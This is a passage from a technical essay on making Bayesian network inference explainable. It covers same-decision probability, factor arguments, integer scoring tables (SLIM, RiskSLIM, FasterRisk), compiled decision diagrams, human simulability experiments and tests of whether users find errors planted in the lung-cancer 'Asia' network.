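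A table can also agree on today's decision while being wrong about how secure that decision is. The same-decision probability, which Darwiche and Choi proposed in 2010, measures this security. It is the probability that someone who has already observed some findings, **x**, would make the same decision after observing the remaining ones, **y**:

$$\text{SDP}=\sum_{\mathbf{y}}P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\cdot\big[\text{decision}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\text{decision}(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

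The square bracket is 1 if the decisions match and 0 if they do not.

Suppose a patient has an abnormal X-ray and the clinic has not yet tested for tuberculosis. The probability is 48.9%, so at a 30% threshold the clinic would do a biopsy. The tuberculosis test has a 9.2% chance of coming back positive, which would lower the probability to 5.5% and cancel the biopsy. A negative result would raise the probability to 53.3%, and the biopsy would go ahead. The same-decision probability is therefore 90.8%. At a 50% threshold, the clinic would initially decide against a biopsy and only a negative test would reverse that decision, so the same-decision probability is 9.2%.

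Someone relying on the one-row table would calculate a same-decision probability of 100% at both thresholds and see no reason to order the tuberculosis test. This could be a serious fault for an expert auditing a diagnostic model, and neither the average error nor the agreement on current decisions would reveal it.

*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) uses the same-decision probability to explain decisions. It applies the measure to the Asia network to decide whether a patient is a smoker, given evidence of tuberculosis or cancer, and reports a confidence of 83.88% with a threshold of 55%. Derks (2024), in *Explainable Bayesian networks*, also uses the measure to decide when to stop collecting evidence.

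### Which calculation counts as correct

Sevilla tested his scoring tables against variable elimination, which is exact. Both papers on factor arguments used message passing instead, which is approximate on networks with loops. Sevilla and colleagues note that it may not converge on such networks, although they later call its results "exact inference".

The loop in the Asia network has a small effect on the accuracy of message passing. For a patient whose only finding is shortness of breath, the exact probability of lung cancer is 10.3%, but message passing settles at 11.5%, a difference of 0.13 in log-odds. If the X-ray is also abnormal, the exact probability is 62.1% and message passing gives 61.4%.

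Errors of this size in the reference hardly matter for factor arguments, because their own errors on Asia are several times larger. They would matter for a scoring table with a median error of 0.15, but Sevilla compared that table with an exact method. ALARM, the anaesthesia network, has more loops, so message passing could be further from the exact answer there.

The full inference, even when computed exactly, is still only the output of a model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple models to the outputs of neural networks and found that some matched the network closely but lost the predictive advantage that justified using it. In several cases they predicted the data less well than a linear model trained directly on it. This need not happen with a Bayesian network, but a small average distance from the full inference does not guarantee that the simplified version keeps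 what the Bayesian network learned.

### Results for scoring tables

Sevilla reported a median log-odds error of 0.15 for his scoring table on the Asia network. This means the table was off by no more than 3.7 percentage points for half of all possible inputs, which would be good enough for many purposes. However, the median doesn't show how large the errors were for the other half, and the test gave equal weight to common and very rare combinations of findings.

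The table was less accurate on larger networks. Sevilla's example was CHILD, a 20-variable network for diagnosing heart disease in newborns, where the results were off by about 0.5, or up to 12 percentage points for a probability near 50%. He suspected a systematic error but did not know how to find it. One plausible source is that delta propagation gives equal weight to rare and common values.

### Results for factor arguments in 2021

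Sevilla tested factor arguments on 200 random queries for each of two networks. In each query, a program chose some variables as evidence and another as the target. It then multiplied the target's prior odds by the effects of all the arguments it found, and compared the result with that of message passing. As a baseline, he calculated the error of using the prior alone.

| Network | Method | Median log-odds error | Mean log-odds error | Median probability error | Mean probability error | 95th percentile of probability error | Exact matches |
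|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Arguments | 0.77 | 1.28 | 4.97% | 7.78% | 27.80% | 8.0% |
| Asia | Prior only | 0.86 | 1.49 | 5.47% | 17.20% | 86.97% | 11.5% |
| ALARM | Arguments | 1.63 | 2.01 | 3.43% | 8.55% | 37.26% | 4.0% |
| ALARM | Prior only | 1.62 | 2.06 | 10.72% | 22.41% | 81.75% | 7.0% |

The arguments' mean probability error is less than half the prior's on both networks. On Asia, nearly all of the gain comes from avoiding very large mistakes. The median error falls only from 5.47 to 4.97 points, while the 95th percentile falls from 87 to 28.

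ALARM shows the reverse pattern. Compared with ignoring the evidence, listing all the arguments cuts the median probability error by two thirds but leaves the median log-odds error almost unchanged (1.63 with the arguments, 1.62 without them).

Both results can be true if the arguments tend to move the probability in the right direction but too far. Suppose the correct probability is 90%. A prior that is 1.6 too low in log-odds gives 64.5%, and an argument total that is 1.6 too high gives 97.8%. The log-odds errors are the same size, but the probability errors are 25.5 and 7.8 points. Whether the arguments have helped depends on whether the user needs to tell 90% from 98%. That difference could be important in anaesthesia, where many of the events users want to predict are rare and dangerous.

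In the last column, repeating the prior gave exactly the right answer in 23 of the 200 Asia queries, presumably because the evidence was irrelevant to the target. The arguments gave exactly the right answer in only 16. If both methods were tested on the same queries, the arguments changed a probability that should have stayed the same in at least seven of them, unless the difference is just rounding.

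The newer method's median of 0.77 on Asia is not directly comparable with the scoring table's 0.15, because the two tests used different inputs and references, and the scoring table was for a fixed target. The difference is therefore not enough to conclude that the newer method is much worse. Comparing the two on the same queries would be easy and quite informative.

### The 2024 results and the claim of close imitation

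Sevilla and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, including Asia, CHILD and ALARM, again with 200 random queries each. The mean probability error ranged from 7 to 14 percentage points, which they call "somewhat large". The Spearman correlation with message passing was 0.92 or higher on every network. Neither measure got steadily worse as the networks grew.

They also found that the arguments carried too much weight. When they plotted the log-odds from message passing against the log-odds from the arguments, the slope was below 1, so a one-unit difference between two argument totals corresponded to less than one unit in the message-passing result. Random errors in the argument totals would also flatten the slope, so noise may account for some of this. Scaling down all the arguments would not fully fix the problem, because some, such as the one from an abnormal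 X-ray in the Asia network, are already too weak.

Joining more paths into one argument did not noticeably improve accuracy, so the error probably comes mostly from the formula for a single step rather than from interactions the search missed.

In 2021, Sevilla wrote that the method's accuracy "is not good", though better than the baseline, and that the method was probably right qualitatively. The 2024 paper concludes that the approach can "rather precisely imitate" message passing. The results do not justify this more favorable assessment, because the method had not become noticeably more accurate. The 2021 mean errors of 7.8 and 8.6 points fall within the 2024 range.

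The only support for the stronger claim is the rank correlation, which is weak evidence here. Each query had a randomly chosen target, and the argument method starts from that target's correct prior. In the Asia network, the priors run from 1% for tuberculosis to 50% for smoking, so a method that ignored the evidence would still put many queries in roughly the right order. The 2024 results do not include a prior-only baseline, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.92 came from the arguments.

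Factor arguments usually move the probability in the right direction and prevent many of the worst mistakes. But their average error is around 10 points, and some queries are off by 30 or more, which is too inaccurate for anyone who intends to use the resulting probability.

An average also doesn't show users when to distrust the result. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), which discusses simplified models in general, recommends reporting the fraction of test cases where the fit is acceptable and flagging the regions where it is not. For the one-row table, adding the note "do not use once tuberculosis is confirmed" would remove the largest probability error while excluding only 1% of patients.

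### Exact alternatives

All of these results are averages over test cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes simplified models judged by such averages from "faithful surrogates", which must give the same output as the original on every possible input. Researchers have achieved this for the decisions of Bayesian networks, but not for their probabilities.

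Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, convert a network that answers a yes-or-no question into a decision diagram. The user starts at the top, looks up the finding named there, follows the branch for its value, and repeats this until reaching "yes" or "no". For the X-ray and tuberculosis test, a biopsy threshold of 30% gives a diagram with two questions:

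- If the X-ray is normal, the answer is no.
- If the X-ray is abnormal, the answer is no with confirmed tuberculosis and yes with tuberculosis ruled out.

This simplified version agrees with the full inference for all four kinds of patient. It handles explaining away because the meaning of a finding can depend on the branch that led to it.

To build a diagram, the program adds one finding at a time and branches on its values. Each branch leaves a smaller classifier that decides from the remaining findings. If two of these classifiers would make the same decision whatever the remaining findings are, the program merges their branches. Without merging, the number of branches would double with every yes-or-no finding.

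In one example, Shih and colleagues compiled a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes into a diagram with 630 nodes. The diagram's decisions are guaranteed to match the classifier's on all 65,536 possible voting records. The classifier was right about the party 91% of the time, and the diagram makes the same mistakes in the other 9% of cases.

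The diagram no longer contains the probabilities. Another of their examples decides university admissions from work experience, entrance exam, grades and whether the applicant has applied before, with a threshold of 50%. One applicant has a probability of 56.4% and another has 99.7%, but the result for both is "yes". *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) also compiles a network into a diagram of its decisions so that a program can check them. Again, the diagram is equivalent to the network only after someone has chosen a threshold.

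A new threshold can require a new diagram, although some decisions stay the same over a wide range of thresholds. In the X-ray example, any threshold between 5.5% and 53.3% gives the same two questions. A program can sometimes calculate such a range. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) compares two versions of a network for detecting tampering, one with an initial pool of 10 items and the other with 20, and finds that they always support the same decision if the threshold is at least 0.2592. The same kind of check could show that a scoring table is safe to use only for some thresholds.

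The 2018 method handled only networks with a simple tree structure. In the worst case, the size of its output still grew exponentially with the number of findings, and Shih and colleagues proved that the conversion is NP-hard even for the simplest networks, in which every finding depends directly and only on the class. A later algorithm worked on networks of any structure but was slow. Zhang and Darwiche (2026) report a much faster algorithm that also allows more than two possible answers in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*.

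With a limit of four hours per problem, the new algorithm solved 492 of 554 test problems from five networks of 54 to 223 variables, while the previous algorithm solved 166. On four hard problems with 22 yes-or-no findings each, the new algorithm cut the time from between 3 and 8 hours to between 12 seconds and 32 minutes. The resulting logical circuits had between 5 and 2,894 nodes, and each covered 4,194,304 possible inputs.

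These networks have many more variables than the 20 or so that Sevilla and colleagues recommend for factor arguments, but the tasks differ. Zhang and Darwiche assume that the target has no parents and that the findings have no children. In the Asia network, lung cancer has smoking as a parent, so it cannot be the target unless the network is changed. The input must also include a value for every finding, whereas a scoring table or list of arguments can work with whichever findings are known.

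A circuit with 2,000 nodes is no easier to read than the network, but a program can extract short reasons from the circuit that hold without exception. In one of Zhang and Darwiche's examples, a network uses a CT scan, heart rate and blood pressure to assign patients to one of three types of disease. A patient with high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate gets type 2. The program's output is that high blood pressure and a positive scan are enough for this diagnosis, whatever the heart rate. A physician can disagree with that statement, but it correctly describes what the network would decide for such patients.

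## Simulability: whether people can work the model out by hand

Simulability depends on what people manage to do with a table on paper. Researchers use the word for two abilities, predicting a model's output and carrying out the calculation that produces it. Experts who audit a model need to be able to do the calculation.

### Predicting the output and carrying out the procedure

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the stricter definition, that a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude, which is still roughly the difference between a minute and a day.

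Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to make one prediction. A decision tree with a thousand nodes may need only ten questions for any one patient, and a scoring table may have a hundred rows, of which only six apply to a given patient. A physician can check that patient's result by reading those six rows, but has to read all hundred to approve the table. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

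*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes two tests. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is true. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. In the chest clinic, a forward question might ask for the probability of lung cancer in a smoker with an abnormal X-ray (64.6%). A counterfactual question might ask which finding would bring that patient below a biopsy threshold of 30%. One answer is confirmed tuberculosis, which lowers the probability to 10%.

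Later researchers changed both tests. In the version of the counterfactual test described in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the experimenters edit the input and the participant predicts the new output, because this is easier to run on a large scale. The paper also criticizes the variety of forms that forward tests take. In three earlier studies, participants predicted outputs for the same items used to explain the model, so they could have succeeded from memory alone.

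Most of these tests score only the answer, even when the definition of simulatability includes the process. *Proto-lm* (2023) defines simulatability as the ability to replicate a model's decision-making process, then measures the percentage of outputs that annotators reproduce. *ConSim* (2025) replaces the person with a language model, gives it examples of another model's predictions, and measures the share of new predictions it guesses correctly. This is a sensible way to compare explanations of neural networks that nobody could calculate by hand, but it provides very little evidence about whether a physician can use a scoring table.

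For a scoring table, correct answers are weak evidence that someone followed the procedure. Suppose the test asks whether the clinic should do a biopsy at a threshold of 50%, given an X-ray and a tuberculosis test. A participant who always answers "no" will agree with the full inference for 90% of patients without looking at the table. Mistakes can also cancel out. If a patient has tuberculosis and an abnormal X-ray, the table adds 2.80 for the X-ray and subtracts 2.80 in a context row. A physician who overlooks both rows gets the correct total without examining either number, though an audit should check both.

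### Weights of evidence and the cost of rounding

People added up evidence by hand long before Bayesian networks existed. During the Second World War, I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where the codebreakers measured weights of evidence in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, so one deciban is about 0.23 in natural log-odds.

In decibans, the starting value for lung cancer is −12.4, an abnormal X-ray adds 12.2 and smoking adds 2.8. Rounded to −12, 12 and 3, these give a probability of 50% for a patient with an abnormal X-ray and 66.6% for a smoker with an abnormal X-ray. The exact figures are 48.9% and 64.6%, so rounding changes the probabilities by at most about two percentage points. Using decibans doesn't correct for dependence between findings, so the method still needs context rows.

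Two-digit numbers are slower to add than single digits, but coarser rounding can change the result. If we keep the baseline of −2.844 and round the abnormal X-ray from 2.80 to 3, the total is 0.156 and the patient's probability of lung cancer is 54% instead of 49%. At a biopsy threshold of 50%, rounding this one row changes the decision. If we also round smoking from 0.65 to 1, the probability for a smoker with an abnormal X-ray is 76% instead of 65%.

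Medical scores in everyday use have similar origins. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, describe how physicians built two of them. For SAPS II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, they multiplied the coefficients of a statistical model by ten and rounded to the nearest whole number. For CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, a panel of experts agreed on the points. A previous stroke counts for two points, and heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over count for one each.

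### Learning whole-number points from data

Ustun and Rudin's alternative is to have a program look for the best whole-number points directly. Their system, SLIM, uses records of past cases and minimises

$$\frac{\text{misclassified cases}}{\text{all cases}}+C_0\times\text{number of findings used}$$

The points must be whole numbers in a fixed range, such as −10 to 10, and the user can set a maximum number of findings, such as ten. A tiny extra penalty makes the program choose points of 1 and 1 over 2 and 2 when both give the same decisions. The constant *C*₀ is the most accuracy SLIM will give up to remove one finding. If it is 0.02, a finding must improve the share of correct decisions by at least two percentage points to be included in the table.

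SLIM gives only a yes-or-no answer. Its successor, RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016) present in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, gives probabilities. It replaces the count of misclassified cases with the logistic loss,

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right)$$

where *s* is a patient's total score and *y* is +1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 otherwise. The loss is small for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Minimising it tends to produce calibrated probabilities, which means that about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome.

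When RiskSLIM finishes its search, it can certify that no other table within the same limits has a lower value of the quantity it minimises. If the table still performs badly, the user knows that the limits are too strict and can compare the best table of five findings with the best table of eight. An auditor can use this comparison to see how much keeping the table short reduces performance.

The drawback is speed. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes per table. On data about people's incomes, it could not finish a table with more than four findings. On criminal records the limit was two findings, and on credit data it was one. Their own system takes minutes and has three steps:

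1. It builds up a short list of findings with unrounded points between −5 and 5, adding one finding at a time and keeping the ten best lists at each stage.
2. It swaps findings in and out to collect other lists that fit the data almost as well.
3. It multiplies each list's points by a range of constants, usually 20 of them, rounds the results, and keeps the version with the lowest logistic loss.

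The third step addresses the rounding problem. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Plain rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so half of the findings drop out of the model and the first loses almost a third of its weight. Multiplying the coefficients before rounding gives the program a finer grid to round to. It then rounds one number at a time, choosing the change that does the least damage given those already rounded, so that one error can offset another. The user still sees small whole numbers, and only the table that converts totals into probabilities is different.

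The same method works for the chest clinic. If one point is worth 0.7 in log-odds, the baseline becomes −4 points, an abnormal X-ray +4 and smoking +1. A patient with an abnormal X-ray then gets a probability of 50%, and a smoker with an abnormal X-ray gets 66.8%. Single-digit points are about as accurate here as decibans, but they might be less accurate for another network.

FasterRisk often finds several tables that are almost equally good, so the rows of any one table are not the only reasonable account of the data. For example, it produced two five-row tables for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant. Four rows are the same in both: 4 points for an irregular shape, −5 for a clearly defined margin, 2 for a spiky margin and 3 for patients aged 60 or over. The fifth row subtracts 2 points for an oval shape in one table and adds 1 for patients aged 45 or over in the other. Liu and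 colleagues suggest that experts choose the table that best fits their knowledge.

### What short tables cost in predictive accuracy

The usual measure of predictive accuracy for these scores is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two breast-lesion tables had AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on patients left out of the training data. Liu and colleagues consistently got higher AUCs with FasterRisk than with RiskSLIM on the six datasets in their main comparison, and they attribute the difference to the multipliers.

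To see how much accuracy we lose by using simple models, we also need to compare them with models that nobody could work out by hand. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) do this in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*. Their program builds a score from many small rules, each of which adds points if a measurement passes a threshold, then merges the rules that use the same threshold. They compared it with logistic regression, an earlier scoring program called AutoScore, and XGBoost, which combines up to a thousand decision trees. The table gives the average AUC over 50 random splits of each dataset.

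| Dataset | Logistic regression | AutoScore | Gradient boosted score | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 0.745 | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Cardio | 0.782 | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| HELOC (credit) | 0.789 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.801 |

The score trails XGBoost by between 0.003 and 0.025. This is a small loss for a model that a person can add up by hand, and on the diabetes data it is well within the variation between splits. The scores contained 17.0 rules on average, compared with 41.4 for AutoScore. They are a little harder to add than FasterRisk's because the points have one decimal place. In a heart failure example, smoking adds 1.1 points and being 70 or older adds 1.6.

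Other recent work focuses on speed or on decisions. *SHAPoint* (2025) reports building a score from the records of 70,000 heart patients in about 5 seconds, compared with 265 seconds for FasterRisk when it also had to choose the thresholds. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) criticises SLIM and RiskSLIM for optimising accuracy or likelihood, because what matters is whether the score leads to good decisions. It optimises the usefulness of the decisions directly.

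None of these figures measures how much accuracy a Bayesian network would lose if it were converted to a short table, because the programs learn from real outcomes, not from a network. Someone could generate artificial patients from the network and use FasterRisk to fit a table to them, but a short table might leave out rows that matter only in rare cases. In the chest clinic, at a biopsy threshold of 30%, correcting for confirmed tuberculosis changes the decision for only 1% of patients. With *C*₀ at 0.02, SLIM would drop the row for that correction, and the table would recommend a biopsy for every patient whose abnormal X-ray is already explained by tuberculosis.

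The scores above also have no context rows unless someone supplies combinations of findings as inputs. Georgantas and Richiardi exclude interactions by design, which makes their tables much easier to use than tables that have to represent explaining away.

### A patient worked out by hand

The following is a shortened scoring table for lung cancer. The log-odds come from the full inference, and each point is worth 0.7.

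| Row | Change in log-odds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.84 | −4 |
| Smoker | +0.65 | +1 |
| Abnormal X-ray | +2.80 | +4 |
| Shortness of breath | +0.68 | +1 |
| Visit to Asia, when the X-ray is abnormal | −0.48 | −1 |
| Tuberculosis confirmed, when the X-ray is abnormal | −2.80 | −4 |
| Tuberculosis confirmed, when the patient is short of breath | −0.64 | −1 |

A second table converts the total into a probability.

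| Total points | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of lung cancer | 5.7% | 10.9% | 19.8% | 33.2% | 50.0% | 66.8% | 80.2% |

For a smoker with an abnormal X-ray, shortness of breath and confirmed tuberculosis, the total is −4 + 1 + 4 + 1 − 4 − 1 = −3, which gives 10.9%. The full inference gives exactly 10%, the risk from smoking alone.

Anyone can do the arithmetic, and an error of one point would change the answer to 5.7% or 19.8%. Choosing the rows is riskier, because a physician who overlooks the context row for tuberculosis and the X-ray gets a total of 1 and a probability of 66.8%.

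That row is at least easy to recognise, since the patient has both findings it lists. Sometimes a patient has both findings and the row still does not apply. For example, a patient may have visited Asia and have an abnormal X-ray, but have tested negative for tuberculosis. The row for the visit seems to fit, but the tuberculosis result blocks the path from the visit to lung cancer. The correct total is 0, which gives a probability of 50%, close to the 53.3% from full inference. (Ruling out tuberculosis adds 0.18, which rounds to no points.) Including the row for the visit gives a total of −1 and a probability of 33.2%, so a clinic with a 50% threshold would wrongly cancel the biopsy.

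To avoid this mistake, the user has to check which paths are open. The chest-clinic network has 14 simple paths to lung cancer, two from each of the other seven variables. One runs from the visit to Asia through tuberculosis, "either disease", dyspnoea, bronchitis and smoking. It is open only if someone has recorded whether the patient is short of breath and the other four variables in between are all unknown. For the smoker in the first example, the user has to check eight paths from the four findings, with 16 intermediate variables, whereas adding up the points takes five additions.

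The table's designer could have the program do this work. The row for the visit could read "visit to Asia, when the X-ray is abnormal and there is no tuberculosis result", and a user could then match the words to the patient's record without looking at the graph. The rows for longer paths would need four or five conditions each, but I expect matching conditions to be much easier than tracing arrows.

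Alternatively, the program could print only the rows that apply to the patient, much as it selects the arguments for each patient in the factor argument method. The user would then replicate only the addition. An expert auditing the selection, the step most likely to go wrong, would still have to check the paths.

### How well people simulate simple models

Researchers who study scoring systems mostly assume that people can use them. Liu and colleagues, for example, print some of their tables so that readers can judge interpretability for themselves. Experiments with people have given less encouraging results.

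For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition question and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, with two to five numerical inputs. They had to give the model's yes-or-no output, then say what it would be after a small change to one input. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets listing what to multiply and add.

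| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would have been right half the time on each yes-or-no question, so a score of 64% is weak evidence that participants could do the calculation. If everyone who could not do it guessed, only about 27% of participants worked out the logistic regression, and about 54% the tree. This correction is crude, because a person can make a mistake in the calculation and still get an answer on the right side of the threshold.

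The logistic regression worksheet is the closest of the three to a scoring table. Participants multiplied each input by a weight with up to two decimal places, added the results and a constant, and typed a formula into a search engine to get the probability. A scoring table with whole-number points needs no multiplication or formula, so people should do considerably better with one. But the worksheet specified exactly which numbers to add, so participants didn't have to decide whether a row applied, as they would with a scoring table.

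Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed to run each model on each input. For one tree, an input that passed through five levels took 17 operations, and one that passed through ten took 32. People needed more time as the count rose, sometimes over half an hour for the neural networks. They also made more mistakes on trees with higher counts, but mistakes showed no clear trend within the other two model types. Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with anything above about 100 operations. Only neural networks exceeded that count in the experiment, so the difficulty could equally come from the type of model.

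An operation count also treats every step as equally hard. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of complexity make explanations harder for people to use. They wrote sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked a recommendation the system had supposedly made, or said whether changing one observation would affect the result. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often conditions were repeated.

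Each new concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line added about 1 second. Repeating conditions had no clear effect. An earlier report on these experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), gives 8.4 seconds per concept in one setting and 4.6 in the other, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is consistent. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules stated a concept in full each time instead of defining it once and using its name.

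This result gives some support for writing the blocking conditions into each row of a scoring table. If it carries over from alien recipes to medical records, a longer row that lists the necessary findings should be quicker to use than one that relies on "this path is open", a difficult, newly defined concept.

None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on the number of correct answers. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why harder rules slowed people down instead of causing mistakes. However, people generally answered questions about a changed observation less accurately and more slowly than questions that only asked for a recommendation. This is a concern for audits because asking what would happen if a finding were different is a natural way to look for faults.

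The selection of participants limits what we can conclude about accuracy. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed 367. They excluded nearly all the others for failing practice questions of the same kind as the real ones. Many were probably rushing to get paid, but others may have been unable to follow the rules, and the results leave them out. Physicians would be more motivated than online workers and would know the subject, but they might also be busier and tempted to replace the table's answer with their own judgement.

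### Evidence from bedside scores

Hospitals could provide evidence of how well people work out a model by hand in practice. Nurses who use an early-warning score on paper look up points for breathing rate, blood pressure and other vital signs, then add them up to decide whether to call a doctor. The charts usually keep the measurements next to the points, so a hospital can recalculate old scores to find out how often the total was wrong, and whether the nurse had misread a row or added the points incorrectly.

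The current version of Britain's National Early Warning Score has something like a context row. It includes a second scale for oxygen levels, which staff should use only for patients with a particular kind of respiratory failure. If staff make more mistakes on this item than on the others, the likely cause is having to choose the right scale. A Bayesian network's scoring table would still be harder to use, because a user may have to make a dozen such choices for one patient.

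### What a test of simulability should measure

Simulability has no standard measure, as *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out. That paper used the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and cites an earlier study that measured how far people's estimates were from the actual output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead limits the model's structure. A limit on the number of rows is easy to enforce, but two seven-row tables can differ greatly in difficulty if only one has context rows.

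For a scoring table, a better test would give physicians the table and perhaps 20 patients, and ask them to tick the rows they use, write down the total and convert it into a probability. Four results would then be worth reporting:

- **Exact replication:** the share of patients for whom the physician ticks the right rows and gets the right total. With whole-number points, there is no need to allow for rounding.
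- **Size of the error:** the difference from the correct total, in points and in probability. A typical error of one point is much less serious than an occasional error of four.
- **Time per patient,** including the patients whom the physician gets wrong or gives up on.
- **The step that failed:** whether the physician missed a finding, used a row whose path was blocked, added incorrectly or misread the conversion table.

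The patients should include several with blocked paths, because a random sample might contain hardly any. The experimenters should report these cases separately, so that good results on easy cases do not hide failures on hard ones. They could also give half the physicians a version with the correct rows already marked. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the difficulty comes from choosing rows.

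A low error rate per row can still produce many wrong selections. If a physician judges each context row correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of the right selection is 74% for a patient with six such rows and 60% for a patient with ten.

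## Scrutability: whether users find errors planted in the reasoning

Sevilla's remaining aim, scrutability, concerns whether users notice mistakes in the network behind a scoring table.

### From correcting a profile to finding a planted error

The term "scrutability" comes from research on programs that adapt to their users. Judy Kay of the University of Sydney used it in the title of *Stereotypes, Student Models and Scrutability* (2000), a conference paper on tutoring systems. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001), she explained it with the example of Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper. The newspaper selects stories using a stored record of her interests, called a user model. If Jane wonders why she keeps seeing items about *Flipper* films, she should be able to open the record and find the reason, perhaps that she once gave high ratings to several children's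 films about animals.

Kay's strongest reason for scrutability was that users should feel in control. People who know that a program has adapted a screen to them wonder what someone else would see and whether they are missing something. Her group therefore stored the source of each entry in the user model, so that a program could show where its assumptions came from. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes a test of Tutor3, a teaching system from the same university. Participants could generally understand how the system had adapted the material and how to change the adaptation, but the test also revealed serious difficulties.

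Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff applied the word "scrutability" to recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products. They listed seven possible aims for an explanation, including transparency (explaining how the system works) and scrutability (allowing users to tell the system that it is wrong). Tintarev later became one of Sevilla's doctoral supervisors, which is probably how he came to include the word in his own list.

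For Kay, and largely for Tintarev and Masthoff, the user is the authority on what counts as an error. A user knows best, for example, whether she likes films about dolphins. A physician doesn't have the same authority over the false-alarm rate of an X-ray, and may reject a correct number or accept a wrong one. Sevilla's version avoids this problem because the experimenter plants the errors, knows the location and size of each, and can mark every answer as right or wrong. However, planted errors may differ from the ones model builders make, partly because a dependence that nobody thought of is much harder to imitate than a mistyped number.

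### What an experimenter can plant

The examples below all use the chest-clinic network, with lung cancer as the target. The last column gives the effect on a scoring table whose rows come from the full inference.

| Planted error | Example | Effect on the scoring table |
|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | No arrow from tuberculosis to "either disease" | Abnormal X-ray rises from +2.80 to +2.98, and all rows about tuberculosis and travel disappear |
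| Reversed arrow | Bronchitis → smoker, with the tables recalculated to fit | None |
| Wrong table entry | X-ray false-alarm rate of 0.50, not 0.05 | Abnormal X-ray falls from +2.80 to +0.66 |
| Wrong sign | Cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers swapped | Smoker goes from +0.65 to −1.75 and bronchitis from +0.26 to −0.33 |
| Evidence counted twice | The radiologist's report on an X-ray entered as a second, independent X-ray | Two rows of +2.80 for one X-ray |
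| False sentence | Text claiming that a visit to Asia makes cancer more likely when the X-ray is abnormal | None |

Some of these errors are much easier to find than others. Almost any physician would object to a table that lists smoking as protective against lung cancer, so an experiment that planted only wrong signs would make nearly any explanation look scrutable.

A missing arrow is harder to find because the rows that remain look right. If each point is worth 0.7, an abnormal X-ray gets four points with or without the arrow from tuberculosis. But the faulty network gives a patient with an abnormal X-ray and confirmed tuberculosis a 53.3% chance of lung cancer, when the correct figure is 5.5%. To find the error, the physician has to notice that tuberculosis is missing from the table.

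Double counting doesn't show up in any single row, because each row is accurate on its own. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray and a report that repeats the finding, the faulty network gives an 81.8% chance of cancer, and someone who adds both rows gets 94.0%. The correct figure is 48.9%, since the report contains no new information. To find the error, the physician has to realise that both rows describe the same film.

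Some reversed arrows are impossible to find from a scoring table. A network with an arrow from bronchitis to smoking can represent exactly the same probabilities as one with the arrow from smoking to bronchitis, so every row of the table stays the same. The mistake matters to someone who wants to know whether giving up smoking would prevent bronchitis, but it makes no difference to a diagnosis, so it would be unfair to count it as a failure of the table. Reversing the arrow from "either disease" to the X-ray does change the table, because "either disease" becomes a collider on the path from the X-ray to cancer. An abnormal X-ray by itself would then add nothing to the evidence for cancer, and a physician would probably notice that.

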